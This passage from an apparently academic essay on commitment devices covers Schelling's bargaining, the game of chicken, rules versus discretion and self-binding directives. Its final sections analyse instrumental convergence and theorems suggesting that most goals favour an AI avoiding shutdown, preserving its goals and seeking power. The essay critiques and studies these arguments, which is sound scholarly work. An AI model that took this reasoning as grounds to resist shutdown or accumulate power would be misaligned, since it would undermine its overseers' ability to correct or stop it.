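Bruno Verbeek raises a more basic problem in *Rational self-commitment* (2007). In his example, Ulysses decides to go home, knowing that he will pass a bar where his friends will invite him in. If he will still want to go home when he reaches the bar, he doesn't need to decide beforehand, because he can decline the invitation. If he foresees that he will give in unless he does something to prevent it, it is hard to see how the decision alone could make going home rational. Defenders of resoluteness have to say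 that deciding gives him a new reason to go home, even though the situation at the bar is the same.

Resolute choice doesn't help people who can't stick to their plans. The gym members in Carrera and colleagues' study went far less often than they expected, and presumably many of them had resolved to go. Willpower saves people the cost of a contract only if they have enough of it, and partly naive people overestimate how much they have. Believing in resolute choice may give them another reason to turn down a restriction that would work.

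### Whose wishes count

The political theorist Jon Elster's book *Ulysses and the Sirens* did much to make Odysseus the standard example. "Ulysses Revisited", the opening chapter of a later book, lists what people may want to protect themselves against, including passion, changes in their preferences and time-inconsistency. They can remove an option, make it more expensive, delay it, or keep themselves from finding out that it exists. Seneca's story about Julius Caesar is an example of the last. After winning the civil war, Caesar came across letters to his rival Pompey from men who seemed to have been neutral or on Pompey's side, and burned them so that he would not be angry with anyone.

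In the same book, *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster describes changing his mind about constitutions. He had seen them as a way for a society to bind itself. He came to agree more with the historian Jens Arup Seip's claim that in politics people "never try to bind themselves, only to bind others", which he thought too stark but closer to the truth. He notes that even Ulysses constrained others, by putting wax in the rowers' ears.

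Elster's doubt is about politics, and he still thought an individual could bind himself. But a similar doubt arises about one person at two times. When a woman signs a contract in the evening to attend a session the next morning, the self who has to get up is not the self who signed. Economists mostly settle the matter by assumption. Amador and colleagues judge every arrangement by the preferences of the planning self, and Laibson adds up costs without the extra discount on the future. This approach has some justification, because on every day except the day of the session, she would prefer to go. But that is the day she has to make the effort, and overruling her then could be no fairer than overruling anyone else who has to do the work.

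In an essay also called *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks his graduate students how the crew know which Ulysses to trust. Homer makes this easy, because only one Ulysses is under a spell.

Doctors face a harder version of the shipmates' problem when someone with, say, bipolar disorder or schizophrenia signs a self-binding directive while well and then refuses treatment in a later episode. When the episode has left her unable to understand the decision, there is a strong case for following her earlier wish. Doctors can assess whether she understands without first deciding whether they agree with her, so the assessment works like proof that a sore knee is really sore.

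The case is harder earlier, when she is becoming ill but still understands what she is refusing. People with schizophrenia sometimes stop taking their medication because they think they have recovered. Treatment at that stage could prevent the most harm, and a directive that waits until she can no longer decide may take effect too late. But she may also have good reasons to refuse that she didn't have when she signed. The side effects could be worse than she expected, or she might now lose a job or custody of a child if she went into hospital. If doctors can't tell these refusals from symptoms, the directive would override both, like the lock without an exemption, and whether she should want it depends on how often her later objections would be right.

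A patient who has been through several episodes remembers refusing treatment and what happened afterwards, whereas Odysseus had never heard the Sirens and had only the sorceress Circe's word for what they would do to him. Once doctors have enforced her directive, she can also decide whether to sign it again. If she renews it while well, that is better evidence of a settled wish than her first signature, because she has now experienced what the directive does. If she cancels it instead, doctors have good reason not to hold her to it.

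## When does having fewer options help against other people?

Having more options can also hurt someone with stable preferences and no trouble resisting temptation, if other people treat her differently because of what she could do. Savers who lock their money away from relatives are protecting themselves against this. Schelling built his theory of bargaining on the same idea.

In Thomas Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer says he will pay no more than $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe him, because even at $19,000 he would be better off buying than walking away. So the buyer makes a legally enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, so he would rather walk away. If the seller prefers $16,000 to no sale, she has to accept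 it.

Without the bet, it would be sensible for the buyer to pay 17,000 if he had to, and the seller could exploit that. Schelling wrote that freedom in bargaining "may be freedom to capitulate".

The seller can get around the bet by offering the third person a small sum to release the buyer, since that person gets nothing if the house sells for 16,000. Schelling suggested betting with many people, because finding them all and buying them off might cost the seller too much.

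Schelling thought that real negotiators do something similar. Before wage talks, union officials may convince their members that the company can afford $2 an hour and that only incompetent negotiators would settle for less. The officials then can't accept $1.60, even if they want to, and the company knows it. But Schelling admitted that an observer can seldom tell whether negotiators use this tactic deliberately. *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006), a critique of his work on bargaining, argues that he misrepresented what happened over Cuba and Vietnam, two of the cases he used to support his approach. These doubts don't affect the logic of the house sale, but they make it less certain how much real bargaining the theory explains.

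### Throwing away the steering wheel

The game of chicken is a simpler example of the same logic. Anna and Ben drive towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The table gives Anna's payoff first.

| | Ben swerves | Ben goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Anna swerves | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Anna goes straight | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each driver wants to do the opposite of what the other does. If both expect Ben to swerve, he will, but nothing in the game gives them a reason to expect that. Suppose instead that neither can predict the other, and that Ben swerves with probability q. Anna gets 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q on average by swerving and 3q by going straight. These are equal when q is 1/2, and the same calculation applies to Ben. So each swerves half the time and gets 1.5 on average, and they crash one time in four.

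Now Anna pulls off her steering wheel and throws it out of the window while Ben watches. He can swerve and get 1 or go straight and get 0, so he swerves, and Anna gets 3. Her menu was worth 1.5 with both options, and it is worth 3 now that she can only go straight. The larger-menu principle fails because Anna can't get the same result by ignoring the option to swerve. As long as she has it, Ben can hope that she will use it.

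This works only if Ben sees that the wheel is gone. If he doesn't notice, he still swerves half the time, so Anna still gets an average of 1.5 (half of 3), and she can no longer swerve if she needs to.

Ben must also believe that Anna can't undo what she has done. If she keeps a spare wheel under the seat, he knows she would rather fit it and swerve than crash. But he doesn't need to be certain that she has no spare. If he thinks she will go straight with probability s, he gets 2 − s by swerving and 3 − 3s by going straight, so he swerves whenever s is above 1/2. This threshold falls as the crash gets worse. If a crash gave each driver −10 instead of 0, he would swerve whenever s was above 1/12.

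Finally, Ben must still be able to respond. Schelling compared this to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which asks who was last able to prevent an accident. Anna gains by leaving that chance to Ben. If he has already thrown away his own wheel, or can't see well enough to react, Anna only makes a crash more likely by throwing away hers.

People can also remove their own options to protect themselves from threats. Robbers gain nothing by threatening a bank manager who can't open a vault until its time lock releases. Schelling also mentions police officers who write a car's licence number on a numbered, unerasable ticket before speaking to the driver, so it is too late for the driver to threaten them.

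Someone who makes a promise also gives up an option, but wants the other side to benefit. Schelling points out that companies have a legal right to be sued. Without it, a company could not borrow money, because nobody could make it repay.

### When the other side might be mistaken

Ben might see the wheel fly past but not be sure what it was. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) found that even slight uncertainty about the first player's move eliminates the advantage of moving first.

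*Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) shows why with a game adapted from his example. The game resembles a market with two firms. The leader chooses how much to produce, and the follower chooses after receiving a signal about the leader's choice. The leader's payoff is listed first.

| | Follower produces a little | Follower produces a moderate amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leader produces a lot | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
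| Leader produces a moderate amount | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the signal is always right, the leader should produce a lot. The follower then does best to produce a little, and the leader gets 4.80. If the leader produced a moderate amount, the follower would too, and the leader would get only 3.20.

If the signal is instead wrong 1% of the time, a follower who is sure the leader will produce a lot will treat a "moderate" signal as a mistake and still produce a little. But then the leader would do better by producing a moderate amount and earning 6.40, so the follower can't be right to feel sure. The only equilibrium in which both firms choose with certainty is the one where both produce a moderate amount, as they would if the leader could not commit.

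The same reasoning weakens Anna's position less. According to Huck and Müller, Bagwell found that when the signal is noisy, the equilibria in which no player randomizes are exactly those the players would have if they moved at the same time. In chicken, these include the one where Anna goes straight and Ben swerves, so she can still get her way, but it is no longer guaranteed.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) object in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ignoring equilibria in which players choose partly at random. In Huck and Müller's game, the leader can produce a lot 99% of the time and a moderate amount otherwise. When the signal is "moderate", it is equally likely to be right or wrong, so the follower has no reason to prefer either response. If she produces a little in 49% of these cases, the leader has no reason to change either, and gets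 about 4.78 on average. Occasionally producing a moderate amount therefore lets him keep almost all of his advantage.

Huck and Müller had 120 economics students play the game five times, against a different opponent each time. With perfect signals, 15 of the 20 leaders produced a lot in the first round and 14 in the last. Huck and Müller think some leaders got bored. When 1% of signals were wrong, the number of leaders producing a lot rose from 13 to 19. When 10% were wrong, it rose from 7 to 14, and 12 of those 14 got the response they wanted.

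So a little noise did not remove the leader's advantage in practice, although inexperienced leaders were less willing to rely on a signal that was often wrong. Theory doesn't guarantee this result. In *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage*, Schlag and Oechssler (2001) applied many models of learning and evolution to Bagwell's example and found that almost all of them allow the outcome in which the leader has no advantage.

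### Choosing not to look

Huck and Müller's leaders always moved first, so the experiment did not test whether people would give up an option to influence someone else. Poulsen and Roos (2009) tested this in *Do People Make Strategic Moves*, with 254 people at the University of Copenhagen. Two players, A and B, each demanded a share of 100 points. If their demands added up to 100 or less, each player got their demand. Otherwise, neither got anything.

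A and B had to divide 100, and A made the first demand. If B could see that A had demanded 80, the best B could do was ask for 20, and A could take advantage of this. In one version of the game, B could choose beforehand not to see A's demand, and A learned of this choice before making the demand. If B chose not to see it, A had no reason to expect B to give way, and an even split was the obvious choice.

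Fewer than 40% of the B players chose not to look at A's demand in the first of 15 rounds, but over 85% did so by the end. When B did not look, A asked for 50 points on average and B earned 46, compared with 63 and 31 when B looked. In another version, A could not tell whether B had chosen to look, and only 18% of the B players chose not to. They earned 21 points on average, compared with 34 for those who looked, because A still made large demands and B could not adjust to them without seeing them.

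People can therefore learn to restrict themselves only when it helps. But learning this took many rounds of a simple game, and someone buying a house gets far less practice. Poulsen and Roos cite an experiment with a more complicated market game, in which many people waited for the other player to move even though moving first was always better.

### A government that should not be free to choose

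In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) argued that a government can do better without discretion, even if its goals never change and it knows exactly how the economy works. They assumed that unemployment falls below its usual rate only when inflation is higher than people expected.

Their argument works with simple numbers. Let x be inflation and xᵉ the inflation that people expect, both in per cent. The usual unemployment rate is 5%, and a surprise of one point in inflation lowers it by one point:

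$$u = 5 + x^e - x.$$

The government wants to keep the total cost of unemployment and inflation as low as possible:

$$L = 2u + \tfrac{1}{2}x^2.$$

If people expect no inflation and get none, the loss is 10. But once they expect none, the government can choose inflation of 2%, which cuts unemployment to 3% and the loss to 8. Above 2%, the harm from extra inflation outweighs the benefit of lower unemployment.

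People understand this and expect 2% from the start. The government's best choice is still 2%, because a lower rate would now push unemployment above 5%. Unemployment stays at 5%, and the cost is 12. If a law required zero inflation, the cost would be 10.

| | Inflation | Unemployment | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People expect zero, and the government surprises them | 2% | 3% | 8 |
| A binding rule of zero inflation | 0% | 5% | 10 |
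| The government chooses freely, and people expect it | 2% | 5% | 12 |

Kydland and Prescott stress that the government considers all the future effects of each decision, but by the time it decides, people have already formed their expectations. In Strotz's framework, discounting at a constant rate was enough to make people keep to their plans, but the government has the additional problem that other people anticipate what it will do. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that the result holds even if all households are identical, so it doesn't depend on conflicts of interest among citizens.

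Kydland and Prescott give two other examples. A government may prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain, but if people do, it will want to build dams to protect them. People know this, so they build there unless a law forbids it. Likewise, once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to refuse it patent protection, but inventors who expected this would have less reason to invent.

### The cost of not being able to adapt

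A zero-inflation rule also binds the government in emergencies. Suppose the best inflation rate is h points above zero in half of all years and h points below in the other half, and the government learns which only after people have formed their expectations. Under the strict rule, the average cost is 10 + h²/2. A government that is free to choose sets inflation 2 points above the best rate each year, so people expect 2% on average, and the average cost remains 12.

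If h is 1, the loss under the rule is 10.5, which is better than discretion. If h is 3, the loss is 14.5, which is worse. The rule is worth having only if h is below 2. A rule that let inflation follow the best rate would do better still, with a loss of 10, but people would have to be able to check what the best rate was, the same problem the gym member with the sore knee had.

Schelling worried that a bargainer might commit to a position the other side can't accept. If the seller in his example needed at least 17,000 dollars for the house, the buyer's bet would prevent a sale that both of them wanted. Both would then gain from cancelling the bet, but the buyer had deliberately made it hard to cancel.

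### When both sides try to commit first

Ben can throw away his steering wheel too, and if they both do it at the same moment, they crash and each gets 0. Schelling illustrates this with two people bargaining by letter who each sign a binding final offer before receiving the other's. Someone who can't receive messages has an advantage, because nothing the other side sends can deter them from committing.

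Suppose that both drivers decide whether to throw away their wheels before they can see what the other has done. If only one does it, the payoffs are 3 and 1. If neither does, they play as before and get 1.5 each. When Ben keeps his wheel with probability k, Anna gets 3k by throwing hers away and

$$1.5k + 1(1-k) = 1 + 0.5k$$

by keeping it. These are equal when k is 0.4. If both drivers behave this way, each throws away the wheel 60% of the time and gets 1.2 on average, less than the 1.5 they would get if the wheels were bolted on. They crash 40% of the time instead of 25%.

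Anna is better off if only she can remove her steering wheel, but both drivers are worse off if both can, so they would gain from a rule against removable wheels. Schelling noted that the fear of both sides committing themselves can deter either from doing so. That fear has some effect here, since each driver keeps the wheel 40% of the time, but both still end up worse off.

### Commitments that depend on the other side's

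Anna could instead commit to a response that depends on what Ben commits to. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) illustrates this with a divorcing couple. Each spouse does better by being aggressive, whatever the other does, but both do worse when both are aggressive than when both cooperate. Each can hire either a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible lawyer, who cooperates with other flexible lawyers and is aggressive towards everyone else. If both hire flexible lawyers, the lawyers cooperate, and neither spouse can gain by switching to a tough one, because the other's lawyer would then be aggressive too.

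Conditional commitments can contradict each other. If two shops each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices can keep both promises. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each commitment depend on the other side's commitment, such as the text of its advertisement or the kind of lawyer it has hired, rather than on what the other side ends up doing.

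In the game of chicken, each driver could fit a device that swerves if the other car has the same device and goes straight otherwise. If both fit it, both swerve and get 2 each. If Ben removes his steering wheel instead, Anna's car goes straight and he gets 0, so he has no reason to remove it. This works only if Anna fits the device before Ben acts. If he has already removed his wheel, she does better to swerve.

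Kalai and colleagues prove that every two-player game with a finite number of options has suitable commitment devices, which each player is free to use or not. With these devices, the players can reach any average payoffs the game allows, as long as each gets at least what they can guarantee themselves, which is 1 in chicken.

When only one side can win, commitment devices can include a fair lottery that needs no referee. Suppose two people want the same indivisible thing, and the winner gets a payoff of 3 and the loser 2. They agree that one of them wins if their numbers match and the other wins if they differ, and then each puts a 1 or a 2 in a sealed envelope. Anyone who picks 1 or 2 with equal probability gets 2.5 on average, whatever the other person does.

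This only partly solves the problem of races. The theorem that allows payoffs of 2 each in chicken also allows 3 for one driver and 1 for the other, so the drivers still have to agree which devices to use. Kalai and colleagues think that talking beforehand would usually be enough, as when a buyer and a seller settle on a contract. They also call their devices mathematical constructs that may not be natural in real life, and they leave open how well devices work when the other side can't fully observe them.

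*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the approach to people who have private information and can commit to revealing it only under certain conditions. It gives examples in which such commitments lead to efficient outcomes that people could not reach if they could only reveal it unconditionally.

### Programs that can show how they will behave

Computer programs may be able to make conditional commitments more easily than people. Kalai and colleagues describe a 2004 model by Moshe Tennenholtz in which two players each submit a program that reads the other's code before choosing a move. A player could submit a program that cooperates only with suitable programs. In practice, the other side may not be able to inspect all of the code, and someone may change it after the inspection.

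In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) propose running software agents on secure hardware that isolates a program and lets outsiders check which program is running. An agent could then credibly commit to forgetting something, which would help people sell ideas. Buyers won't pay for an idea they haven't seen, but once they have seen it, they no longer need to pay. The seller could safely show the idea to a buyer's agent that was certain to forget it if the buyer turned it down. The buyer gives up the option of using the idea without paying, and gains the chance to inspect it before deciding.

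Schlegel and Sun also argue that agents able to forget past offers could bargain more efficiently, because they would not hold out for the sake of a reputation. Their results are theoretical, with no experiments on software agents. They note that researchers have found ways to extract information from this kind of hardware, for example by observing how a program uses memory. If the buyer could recover the idea this way, the seller could not safely rely on the agent forgetting it.

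## Is keeping options open still useful for almost any goal?

The house buyer with his bet, the government with its inflation rule and the player who refused to look at the other side's demand all did better with fewer options. The well-known thesis of instrumental convergence seems to point the other way. According to this thesis, rational agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same instrumental goods, which are things they value because they help them reach other goals. Whatever people want, for example, it usually helps to be alive, to have money, and to have more than one way of getting it.

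The thesis comes from writing on artificial intelligence. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 asked what anyone could predict about a highly intelligent machine without knowing its goals. Bostrom answered that certain means improve the chances of success for "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and that many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them. He listed survival, keeping the same goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Later writers added power and open options.

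Bostrom claims that the things on his list are useful for almost any goal and that agents would therefore pursue them, but the second claim does not follow from the first. Gallow notes in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire would help someone with many goals, but most people don't try to become one because the wealth isn't worth the time it would take. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) writes that he has many uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Commitment devices raise a doubt about the first claim. If having more options can leave someone worse off, keeping options open may help with fewer goals than Bostrom claims.

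### Counting goals

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a precise version of the claim. Their agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each one. A reward function, which represents the agent's goal, assigns each state a numerical reward. Later rewards count for less, at a constant rate per step.

Suppose the agent is at a fork. If it goes left, it ends up in state A for good. If it goes right, it can settle in either B or C. Only the final state matters, and the three states are worth 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Each of the six possible orders is a different goal. A is the best state in two of them, so going left is best for two goals and going right is best for the other four.

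The general proof works by swapping rewards. If left is best for a goal, exchanging the rewards of A and B makes right best. So every goal that favours left has a partner that favours right, and goals for which C is best favour right both before and after the swap. Turner and colleagues show that the same argument works whenever one action leads to a part of the environment that contains a copy of everything the other action leads to. For any set of rewards, at least as many rearrangements favour the action that keeps more options open as favour the other.

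"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines an agent's power in a state as the average reward, across its possible goals, that it could get from there by pursuing each one optimally. When rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state can expect 1/2. An agent that can pick one of two states to stay in permanently can expect 2/3, and with three states it can expect 3/4.

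The result attracted attention because it bears on whether machines would avoid being switched off. Modellers often represent shutdown as a state the agent can never leave, so entering it closes every other option. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent cares about its long-run average reward and could settle into other states instead, most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, dying at once leaves the player in a single final state, while staying alive keeps thousands within reach. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's own scoring.

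Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, gave a more precise figure for "most". In a toy environment with a shutdown state and three other places to stay, avoiding shutdown is best for at least three-quarters of the ways to rearrange the rewards among the states, not just half. They suggest that in Pac-Man, perhaps one reward function in a million would favour dying immediately.

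Even in these models, heading for the position with more power is not always better. Turner and colleagues give an example with two possible first steps, one to a position with power 3/4 and the other to a position with power 2/3. The step to the less powerful position is better for two-thirds of random goals, because for those goals going through the other position is a detour.

### Reasons an ideal agent does not have

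Turner and colleagues make assumptions similar to the conditions under which having more options can never hurt. The agent keeps the same goal and discounts later rewards at a constant rate. It always makes the best available choice, and deciding takes no effort. Each action has the same consequences whatever the agent's goal is, because nobody in the environment responds to what the agent wants.

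An ideal agent with a fixed goal and constant discounting has no present bias, so it has no reason to restrict its later choices. Temptation doesn't affect it either, because its rewards depend only on the states it visits, not on those it passes up. Most of the evidence on smokers, savers, drinkers and gamblers therefore limits the claim that keeping options open is useful for people, but does not weaken that claim for an ideal agent.

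Having many options can hurt an agent that does not always choose well, even when its goals are stable. Turner and colleagues imagine a state with an astronomical number of actions, only two of which lead to the valuable places. An agent that learns by trial and error would almost certainly never find those two, and it would have more real power in a state with fewer options that it could discover. They compare this with a lottery, where anyone can pick the winning ticket, but it seems wrong to conclude that everyone has the power to win.

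Gallow adds that comparing many options takes effort, so it can be rational to prefer a curated list. This reason gets weaker as an agent gets better at finding and comparing options. His other reason is that someone with more options than other people may arouse resentment and competition. That reason doesn't weaken as the agent improves, because it depends on the other people.

### More options or more power

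A strategic commitment can work for an agent with fixed goals and perfect judgment, as it did when Anna threw away her steering wheel. But a defender of instrumental convergence can reply that an agent making such a commitment usually gives up one option to reach more outcomes.

Schelling's company with a right to be sued has fewer options on paper but can reach more outcomes. Without that right, it can't get a loan. With it, the company can no longer borrow money and keep it, but it can either borrow and repay or go without.

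Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines power in a way that supports this reply. An agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries, meaning probability distributions over final outcomes. Its power doesn't depend on how many moves it has along the way, but it does depend on how other people respond, because their responses affect which outcomes it can reach. In one of Tarsney's examples, each friend in a group ordering a pizza has absolute power over it, because they are all so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested.

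Tarsney then asks what an agent would choose if its goals were random, meaning that no outcome was more likely than another to be one it likes. The agent is more likely than not to choose a position that offers every lottery another position offers, plus some more. It is almost certain to choose that position if the position offers room for improvement in every direction, as extra money might. The first result is the principle that a longer menu never hurts, applied to outcomes instead of moves. So the company's case is a counterexample to "more options are always better", but it is consistent with the claim that being able to reach more outcomes is useful.

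Some commitments make a person better off even though they leave her with fewer moves and fewer reachable outcomes. One example is Schelling's time lock on a bank vault. Without the lock, a manager threatened by robbers can hand over the money and go unhurt, or refuse and be injured. With it, she can't hand over the money, and the only outcome is that she is unhurt and the money is safe.

The inflation rule has the same effect on a larger scale. In the earlier example, when people expect 2% inflation, a government without the rule can reach any combination of inflation and unemployment that adds up to 7%. The rule leaves only zero inflation and 5% unemployment, which is better than any of those combinations.

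The lock does give the manager more power to get what she wants. But Gallow warns that if "power" means the ability to achieve one's own ends without giving anything up, then power is useful by definition, in the same sense that free birthday candles are useful. A defender who uses this definition also loses the advantage of the original thesis, which was supposed to make predictions about agents whose goals nobody knows. If power instead means the range of outcomes an agent can reach, whatever its goals, the lock leaves the manager with less power, and she is right to want the lock.

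### When the threat depends on the goal

One could treat the manager as an exception that the theorem allows. She could rank the three outcomes in six ways. The lock is better for the two rankings that put "unhurt and money safe" first, and being able to open the vault is better for the other four. Keeping the option is therefore still better for most goals, as it was at the fork.

But robbers choose a threat to suit their target. If the manager didn't mind being injured, they would threaten her children or her reputation. Whatever she cares about, competent robbers will try to make both giving in and refusing worse for her than being left alone. She does better with the lock for any goal they can threaten in this way.

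The swapping proof does not cover this case, because it rearranges the agent's goals while everything else in the environment stays the same, and the robbers would change their threat if the manager's goals changed. So the theorem supports the usefulness of open options when the agent faces nature or people who ignore what it wants, but gives much less support when people know its goals and can exploit them. Perfect judgment doesn't help here, since the manager makes the best choice in either case.

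#### Paying not to know

Gallow gives an example in which an agent with fixed desires pays to know less. The agent, Sia, wants only paperclips. Yesterday someone analysed her program and predicted whether she would hand over one paperclip in the second of two stages. If they predicted that she would, she received 100 paperclips in advance. Sia knows that the predictions are never wrong. In the first stage, she can pay 90 paperclips to avoid hearing the prediction.

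If Sia hears the prediction, then the 100 paperclips are either already hers or not, and handing one over only costs her one. She will keep it. The predictor will have foreseen this, so she gets nothing. If she doesn't hear the prediction, she regards handing over the paperclip as a sign that she has the 100, and hands it over. She ends up with

$$100 - 90 - 1 = 9.$$

This assumes she follows evidential decision theory, which means choosing the act she would be gladdest to learn she had chosen. Gallow thinks the same points hold under the theory's main rival.

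If Sia could commit in advance to handing over the paperclip, she would have 99 and would not need to pay to stay ignorant. A commitment device would therefore be worth up to 90 paperclips to her, even though she has no present bias and her desires never change.

The example also limits the value of information, another item on the usual list of instrumental goods. Tarsney argues that free information never reduces the set of lotteries available to an agent, because the agent can always act as if it had learned nothing. But Sia can't ignore what she hears, because acting on it will always look better at the time, and what she already has depends on a prediction of what she will do. Nobody can predict people perfectly, but a program that others can read comes closer to Sia's situation.

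### Keeping one's desires or one's choices

Gallow asks which means would be rational for an agent, Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. He draws her desires at random from all possible desires, puts her in various decisions and looks for choices that become more likely than chance would make them. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or better thinking. He does find a bias towards acts that leave less to chance and, more relevant here, biases towards keeping her desires and having more choices later.

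The bias towards more choices is easiest to see in a game with a different prize each day. Sia can take today's prize and end the game, or wait for tomorrow's. If there are five prizes with values drawn from the same distribution, the first is the best only one time in five, so she should wait four times out of five. If she makes a plan at the start and sticks to it, she will probably also wait, because only one of the possible plans takes the first prize.

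This bias can favour risking death. Gallow imagines that Sia can either choose a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and choose again if she survives. More of her possible plans start with roulette than with safety. So, all else equal and if she sticks to her plans, she is much more likely to play, even though she may not survive to make the later choices.

Gallow explains the bias towards keeping desires with an example. Sia can change her desires now, after which she will certainly choose prize *a*, or she can keep them and choose between *a* and *b*. She may also care whether she has changed, so there are three outcomes: she changes and gets *a*, keeps her desires and gets *a*, or keeps them and gets *b*. If the values of all three are drawn in the same way, keeping her desires is the better choice two times in three.

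In that example the two biases agree, because keeping her desires also keeps both prizes within reach. They can conflict if she may not be able to keep her desires. Suppose that one of two prizes will turn out to be worth 10 to her by her present desires and the other nothing. She is 80% sure today which is which and will know for certain tomorrow. If she commits herself today, she can expect 8. If she waits, she gets 10, unless her desires have flipped by tomorrow and she picks the wrong prize. With a probability *r* that this happens, waiting is worth

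$$10(1 - r),$$

so she should bind herself if *r* is more than 20%.

Waiting keeps more choices open, but committing now serves her present desires better. She is in much the same position as Odysseus before he reached the Sirens, even though she discounts at a constant rate and nothing tempts her today. The only change is that she can't count on the person who chooses tomorrow to want what she wants now.

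If she could protect her desires directly, she would get 10 and still be able to choose either prize. But protecting them would be a commitment too, since it would stop her from acting on different desires. So an agent that follows Bostrom's advice to keep the same goals already has a reason to remove some of its future options.

Not everyone agrees that rationality favours keeping one's goals. Gallow describes a case in which Sia wants to press a button that will change her desires, so the best way to satisfy her current desires is to change them. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, defends the more general view that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If that is right, Sia may still have reasons to bind herself, such as other people's threats, but she would not be irrational to let her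 desires change.

Gallow stresses that these biases may be small. People asked to name a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to say either. Likewise, a choice can be more likely than another and still be unlikely.

### What the count can predict

Thorstad doubts that counting states or rearranging rewards reveals much about how a real agent would behave. He proposes replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

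If this conclusion is right, there is an easy way to get machines to retire. A likely objection is that a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same. But then the number of states an agent can reach is a poor guide to what it will choose, including when the choice is about shutdown.

The objection seems right about counting, because whether two outcomes count as different depends on what the agent cares about. Ten doors into the same room are no better than one. The objection weakens the everyday idea behind the theorem less, because the things people can do while alive differ in ways that matter to most of them. Commitments also show that the value of options depends on goals. The government had many options on its line, but they were all worse than the one it could reach under the rule.

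Thorstad also questions why rearranged goals should matter. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers gives a possible set of values, but not necessarily one he could easily have had. If he had many other ways to harm her, harming her would be best in many more rearrangements, but he would be no more likely to do it. He thinks the same holds for an intelligent agent that learns its values from reasonably good, if imperfect, training.

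Turner and colleagues partly accept this. They note that designers try to specify good rewards, so not all rearrangements are equally likely, but they think it may still be hard to find rewards that don't favour seeking power. They also say their results do not prove that superintelligent machines would seek power. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how likely training is to produce different goals, which a proof about all possible goals can't settle. Turner and colleagues, Gallow, Tarsney and Thorstad all argue from models and examples, and none of them tested whether a working AI agent would bind itself if given the chance.

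Another dispute is over what it means for an act to promote a goal. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's thesis needs an account of promotion, and gives reasons to doubt that existing accounts can support the thesis's more alarming conclusions.

Tarsney, writing partly in response to Gallow and to an earlier paper by Thorstad, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, defends a modest version of the thesis. He thinks power is useful for most goals, but proves that nobody can rank every pair of positions by power without knowing something about the agent's goals. Suppose there are five possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other four equally likely. The other lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. The table shows the expected value of each position for two kinds of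 agent, with a good outcome worth 1 and a bad one worth 0.

| | Can rule out one outcome | Can make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that likes every outcome but one | 1 | 0.86 |
| Agent that likes only one outcome | 0.25 | 0.43 |

Many commitments give up some chance of the best outcome for protection against the worst, or the reverse. An agent that is easy to please wants the protection, while one that is hard to please wants the better chance of the best outcome. The time lock protects the manager from robbers but stops her from opening the vault at night for a good reason, so whether she should want it depends on her goals as well as on the robbers.

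Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts behaviour best when an agent has a good chance of absolute power, meaning it could bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position can be better for an agent that maximises its expected satisfaction, whatever it wants. If the agent lives among others who are roughly as strong, seeking power is risky and can mean giving up other things it values, such as a quiet private life. In that case, knowing that power is useful may not help much in predicting what the agent will do.

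The strategic reasons for having fewer options also fade as an agent gets stronger. A manager who could easily overpower any robber would have no use for a time lock. But while an agent is still becoming that strong, people who fear what it could do with its options may refuse to deal with it or join forces to stop it. Like the company that lenders can sue, it may have to give up some options before anyone will help it.
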